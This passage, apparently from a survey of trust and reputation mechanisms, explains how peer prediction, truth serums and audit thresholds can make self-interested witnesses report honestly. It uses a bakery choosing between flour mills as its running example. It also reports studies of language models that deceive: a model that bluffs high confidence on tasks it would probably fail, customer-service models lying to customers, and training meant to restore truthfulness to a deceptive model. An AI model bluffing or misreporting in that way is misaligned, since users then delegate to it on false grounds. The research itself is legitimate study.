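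That measure may slightly overstate ETL's performance. A player that always defects against a random opponent averages 3 points, which counts as a success. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, averages 2.25 against the same opponent, which counts as a failure. Some of ETL's lead over tit-for-tat could therefore come from exploiting the random player.

Without reports, an agent has to suffer a bad outcome before its trust falls, and nobody can warn it about a partner it has never met. ETL also doesn't record which agent did what. An agent that finds no food on the platform doesn't know which of the agents above took too much, and it couldn't avoid that agent anyway, because they all change floors.

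This makes sense in a game with anonymous players, where the only decision is how cooperative to be. It would be little help to the bakery, which has to choose between mills. A late delivery from East Mill would lower the program's trust in the whole market, including the mills that had always delivered on time.

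## Can witnesses be given reasons to tell the truth?

Besides discounting or exposing lies after witnesses tell them, a learner may be able to change what witnesses gain from their reports, so that honesty is in their interest and the truthfulness assumption is closer to true. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants do what the designer wants. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that this makes a system less dependent on detecting lies, provided that the design's assumptions about the participants hold.

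### A market for reports

A self-interested witness often has no reason to be honest, or even to report at all. In *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, Jurca and Faltings (2003) point out that any report helps the witness's competitors. A good report about another agent also slightly lowers the witness's own relative standing, while a made-up bad report raises it.

Their remedy is a market run by broker agents that trade only in reports. Before each deal, an agent buys its partner's reputation from a broker at a price F. After the deal it can sell a report, which is 1 if the partner cooperated and 0 if it cheated. The broker waits for the next report about the same partner, then pays C if the two match and nothing if they don't. The payments should meet two conditions:

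- an agent that reports truthfully earns at least F per purchase on average, so it loses no money
- an agent that reports falsely earns at most F on average, so it makes no profit and normally loses money over time.

The brokers set F to the recent average payout, which lets them break even.

Suppose a mill is punctual 90% of the time. Two deliveries in a row have the same outcome with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If C is 1 and the other witnesses are honest, an honest witness earns 0.82 per report and one that inverts its reports earns 0.18. If every purchase leads to a deal, F settles near 0.82, so the honest witness breaks even and the inverter loses 0.64 per report.

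But a witness that always reports "punctual" earns 0.9 and makes a profit. After a late delivery, the next one will still be punctual nine times out of ten, so reporting the late one truthfully earns only 0.1 on average. Jurca and Faltings's argument avoids this problem by assuming that the partner will behave next time as it did last time. They also assume the other agents report truthfully.

In a simulation of 10,000 trading agents, honest agents became richer than liars when 1% of agents lied. Later runs had a larger share of liars, who inverted their reports, always reported cheating, or answered at random. None of these liars used the lie that the payment rewards, which is to always praise one's partners.

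### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Paying for agreement works better when one bad delivery makes another likely. Suppose the bakery's program pays a witness 1 if its report about a mill matches that of another witness, its peer. A witness that saw a success expects an honest peer to report success with probability 0.8, so it expects to earn 0.8 by telling the truth and 0.2 by lying. A witness that saw a failure expects an honest peer to report failure with probability 0.7, so it expects to earn 0.7 by telling the truth and 0.3 by lying. In both cases, a witness with an honest peer earns more on average by being honest. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no witness gains by changing its strategy alone.

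Always reporting "success" is another equilibrium. If the peer always says "success", a witness that saw a failure earns 1 by saying the same and nothing by telling the truth. Witnesses also earn more in this equilibrium than they would by being honest, even though their reports contain no information. The probabilities above imply that witnesses see a success 60% of the time, so honest witnesses match in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 76% of cases, while witnesses that always say "success" match every time.

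A minority of dishonest witnesses can be enough to make lying more rewarding than honesty. Let c be the share of possible peers that always report "success", with the rest honest. A witness that saw a failure has an expected reward of 0.7(1 − c) if it tells the truth and c + 0.3(1 − c) if it lies. Lying has the higher expected reward once c exceeds 2/7, or about 29%, and each witness that switches to lying raises c further.

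### Paying for what a report predicts

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed *peer prediction*. A central program pays each witness according to how well the program can use their report to predict what another witness will say.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies a customer 85% of the time and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied customer should still think there is a 54% chance that the next customer will be satisfied, so paying customers to agree with the next one would reward them for hiding a bad experience.

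Under the logarithmic version of peer prediction, the payment is the natural logarithm of the probability that the central program gave to the peer's actual report. A report of satisfaction leads it to predict another with probability 0.71, and a report of dissatisfaction leads it to predict satisfaction with probability 0.54. If a dissatisfied customer falsely claims to be satisfied, there are two possible effects:

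- If the peer reports satisfaction, the lie gains ln 0.71 − ln 0.54 = 0.27.
- If the peer reports dissatisfaction, the lie loses ln 0.46 − ln 0.29 = 0.46.

These outcomes have probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46, so the expected score is −0.69 for the truth and −0.75 for the lie, which is about 0.06 lower. The designer can add a constant to make the payments positive, or scale them up to cover the effort of reporting, without changing which report scores best.

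Miller and colleagues prove that some payment rule always makes honesty a strict equilibrium, meaning that a witness who lies alone loses by it. The proof requires the following:

- the central program and the witnesses agree on how likely each level of quality is, and on what customers experience at each level
- quality stays fixed, and customers' experiences are independent given the quality
- different experiences lead a witness to expect different things of its peer
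- the peer reports honestly
- witnesses care only about their expected payment.

A mill that deliberately varied its service could violate the second condition, because one bakery's experience might then say little about the next one's.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) addresses the bias towards popular answers in another way. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than predicted. If bakeries predict that 10% of them will report a late delivery and 20% do, "late" scores well even though most bakeries say "on time".

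### Payments that coordinated lies can defeat

The logarithmic payment still rewards everyone for saying "success". In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh addressed this by paying for agreement about the same task and subtracting agreement between reports about different tasks. In the flour example, honest witnesses' reports agree 76% of the time for the same delivery and 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time for two unrelated deliveries, so the witnesses earn 0.24. Witnesses that always say "success" agree every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the approach to reports with more than two possible values.

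*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes a related design by Kong and Schoenebeck. The design pays each witness an amount equal to the mutual information between the two witnesses' reports, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. A witness can't increase this amount by distorting what it saw, so honesty is one of its best strategies whatever the other witness does.

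The table applies each payment to the flour example.

| Payment | Everyone honest | Everyone says "success" | Everyone reverses the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.54 | −0.22 | −0.57 |
| Agreement minus agreement across tasks | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Mutual information (in bits) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

Witnesses that all reverse the truth earn as much as honest ones in three of the table's four rows. This is the same mirror image that made it impossible to identify an honest population from its reports alone. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves more generally that, for a large class of payment rules whose designer doesn't know the witnesses' prior beliefs, honesty can never earn strictly more than an agreement to swap the labels. The logarithmic score does slightly better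 in the table because it uses the fact that success is more common.

Witnesses can also coordinate on a code. Suppose half the deliveries come from East Mill, and two witnesses agree to report success for those and failure for the rest. Their reports on the same delivery always match, and their reports on different deliveries match about half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment then gives them 0.5 each, more than twice what they would earn by reporting honestly. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a witness applies the same reporting rule to every task.

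*Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) uses an alarm that cuts the score in the payment rule to zero when workers appear to give the same answer to every question. This removes the reward for always saying "success", but honest witnesses of a mill that is never late could presumably set off the alarm too. The alarm also wouldn't detect the East Mill code, because its answers vary.

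A witness may care about something other than the payment. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), which models collusion between academic reviewers, notes that research on honest reviewing has focused on reviewers with no stake in a particular outcome. East Mill's paid witness has such a stake. If the peer is honest, the agreement payment makes honesty after a failure worth 0.4 more than a lie, so any bribe above 0.4 outweighs the reward for honesty. The program could raise its payments, but it would also pay more to colluders whose reports match.

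People don't always follow these incentives. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) discusses laboratory experiments in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction payments. Honesty took little effort in those experiments, and nobody had told the participants that it was an equilibrium.

With language models, a designer can use the reward directly as a training signal. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored a model's answer by how much it helped a second model, the expert, predict a third model's answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an eight-billion-parameter model had lost when earlier training made it deceptive, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. A language model that judged answers directly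 did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same expectations, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. If expectations differ within limits, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts from the same population. But an equilibrium only protects against a model that lies alone, and several copies of one model might learn the same lie.

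### Making a lie a bad bet

If the learner can check some reports itself, it doesn't need to rely on a peer. Suppose an undetected lie gains the witness g, and a lie that the learner discovers costs the witness L, such as a fine or lost business. If the learner checks each report with probability q, a lie is worth

(1 − q)g − qL

on average. This is negative when q is greater than g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 0.2. At one check in four, each lie loses the witness 0.25 on average. Unlike the audits for judging a witness's accuracy, these checks only have to make the next lie unprofitable.

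The formula assumes that every check exposes a lie and that the witness can't predict which reports the learner will check. If a check exposes only 80% of lies, the learner must check more than a quarter of reports. The threshold also rises with the gain from lying. If a lie about a year's supply of flour gains the witness 20 and the loss stays at 4, the threshold is 20/24, or 83%. A witness that can open a new account for free may lose nothing when the learner catches it. Even checking every report would then only remove the gain.

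The witness must also respond to the risk of being caught. The customer-service models described earlier lied to distrustful customers, who caught most of their lies, about as often as they lied to trusting ones.

### When checking is expensive

If the threat of checks keeps witnesses honest, the checks find nothing, and the learner may decide that checking isn't worth it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a similar problem between AI users and developers. A developer can build a safe system or save money by building an unsafe one. Over ten rounds, users decide whether to adopt the system and how often to check it. Trust in this model means checking less often. One strategy is to check every round until three in a row have been safe, and then check a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, that averages 4.75 checks instead of ten.

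Users and developers gradually switch to strategies that earn more. In one set of simulations, a safe system was worth 4 to a user, safety cost the developer 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system was only 0.1. The outcome depended on the cost of a check:

- At 0.1, users kept checking and developers settled on safe systems.
- At 0.5, users checked less once systems were safe, developers switched to unsafe ones, and users became vigilant again, so safety rose and fell in cycles.
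- At 1, most users stopped checking, developers exploited this, and users then abandoned the systems.

A larger penalty helps because, if all users adopt without checking, safe development is stable only when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. But if unsafe systems harm users, a state with no users and only unsafe developers is also stable whatever the penalty, so a high penalty doesn't guarantee recovery once users have left.

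In a version where agents learned by trial and error, experimentation kept some users checking. At a checking cost of 2, 56% of developers still built safe systems when agents chose at random 10% of the time, but safe development died out when agents chose at random only 1% of the time.

Bashir and colleagues don't model witnesses, and they treat all users as alike and all developers as alike. Still, a learner that stops checking once reports look honest could start the same cycle. The bakeries could make checks cheaper by sharing a camera at the market gate, and could commit to using it even when they find no lies.

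### Confidence reports and the last job

A witness may also report on its own ability, as when an AI coding agent says how likely it is to complete a task. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, ask whether concern for its reputation would keep such an agent honest. In their model, a user can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a fee that burdens her less than the effort would. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. It knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and can report either one. Some agents always report truthfully, while strategic ones maximise their fees. The user doesn't know which kind she faces or how able it is, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

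In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it always reports "high" if the user delegates after a "high" report. If she trusts it too little to delegate at all, its report makes no difference.

Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in the first of two rounds either. If the user expects every agent to be honest, she attributes a failure after a "high" report to bad luck. An agent with a low chance of success can then report "high" without harming its reputation.

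Reputation can still limit bluffing when one failure would cost the agent its next fee. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next, and suppose a hard task succeeds 15% of the time. Bluffing gains δ but loses 0.85(1 − δ) on average, so the agent always bluffs if δ is above 0.46. Below that, it bluffs only some of the time, and it bluffs more often when the user trusts it more. If its reputation is strong enough that it would keep the next fee after a failure, it always bluffs, however much it values that fee.

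The theorems assume that agents' types stay fixed, that the agent knows its chance of success exactly, and that the user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule but considers only the current round's payoff. The results on bluffing also assume that the user delegates only after a "high" report. They exclude ties and equilibria in which the last round could go better for both sides. The user can't make the fee depend on the outcome, so she can't use a payment like the logarithmic score to reward accurate confidence.

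Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent under 100 combinations of user beliefs and δ. Although the model had its true chance of success, it reported "high" for 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. On real maths questions, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when the researchers asked it directly, and by 19 points in the game. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% in it.

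A user who believed the model's reports would lose an estimated 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the model misreported, she could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer distinguish easy tasks from hard ones well enough.

### Misleading one's own agent

An honest program may pass on false information if its owner has a reason to mislead it. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) studies people who describe what they want to a proxy, a program that then acts for them. Its first theorem is that the most a person can gain by misreporting equals the proxy's "within-range regret", the difference between the best result that any report could get from the proxy and the result of an honest report. The two quantities are nearly the same by definition, but the theorem shows that honesty is optimal exactly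 when the proxy responds to an honest report with the best action that any report could produce.

Suppose a load of flour is worth 200 to a bakery, and a rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. If the winner pays its own bid, a bid of b earns the bakery (200 − b) × b/300 on average, which is highest at b = 100. If a proxy bids whatever value the bakery's owner reports, an honest owner earns nothing, so the owner should report 100. If the winner instead pays the loser's bid, the best bid is 200, so the owner can report the true value.

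When the winner pays its own bid, a proxy that bids half the reported value makes honest reporting optimal. If the platform then caps bids at 40% of the reported value, an owner who honestly reports 200 gets a bid of 80 instead of 100. The owner can restore the bid to 100 by reporting 250.

Dube's second theorem generalises this to any guardrail, meaning a rule that restricts what the proxy can do. A guardrail can't have all three of these properties:

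- an honest report leads to something other than the best action
- the best action remains available through some report
- honesty remains optimal.

If a false report leads to the best action and the honest one doesn't, the owner gains by lying. The theorem assumes that there is a single best action, the guardrail adds no new actions, and the other participants' proxies don't change. Both theorems also assume that the platform follows its published rules and that the proxy responds to each report in a fixed way.

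Dube tested 25 language models as bidding proxies. A cap left bids up to 40 unchanged but let through only 40% of any amount above that. Exaggerating the value paid off with every model, and the best report averaged between 1.2 and 1.8 times the true value. However, Dube applied the cap after the models had bid, without telling them. Most models bid half the reported value, so the result follows largely from the arithmetic of the cap. It is weak evidence about the safety rules developers build into models.

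When five of the models instead chose from a menu of allowed bids, four picked the best bid for an honest owner. A hard limit of 40 also removed the incentive to lie, but it cost owners 16.2 on average because no report could produce the best bid.

The same problem could affect reports about mills. A bakery that needs flour by six might tell its program that the deadline is five, because the program tends to choose cheap mills that run late. If the program then tells other bakeries that a delivery at half past five was late, it passes on its owner's false deadline without lying.
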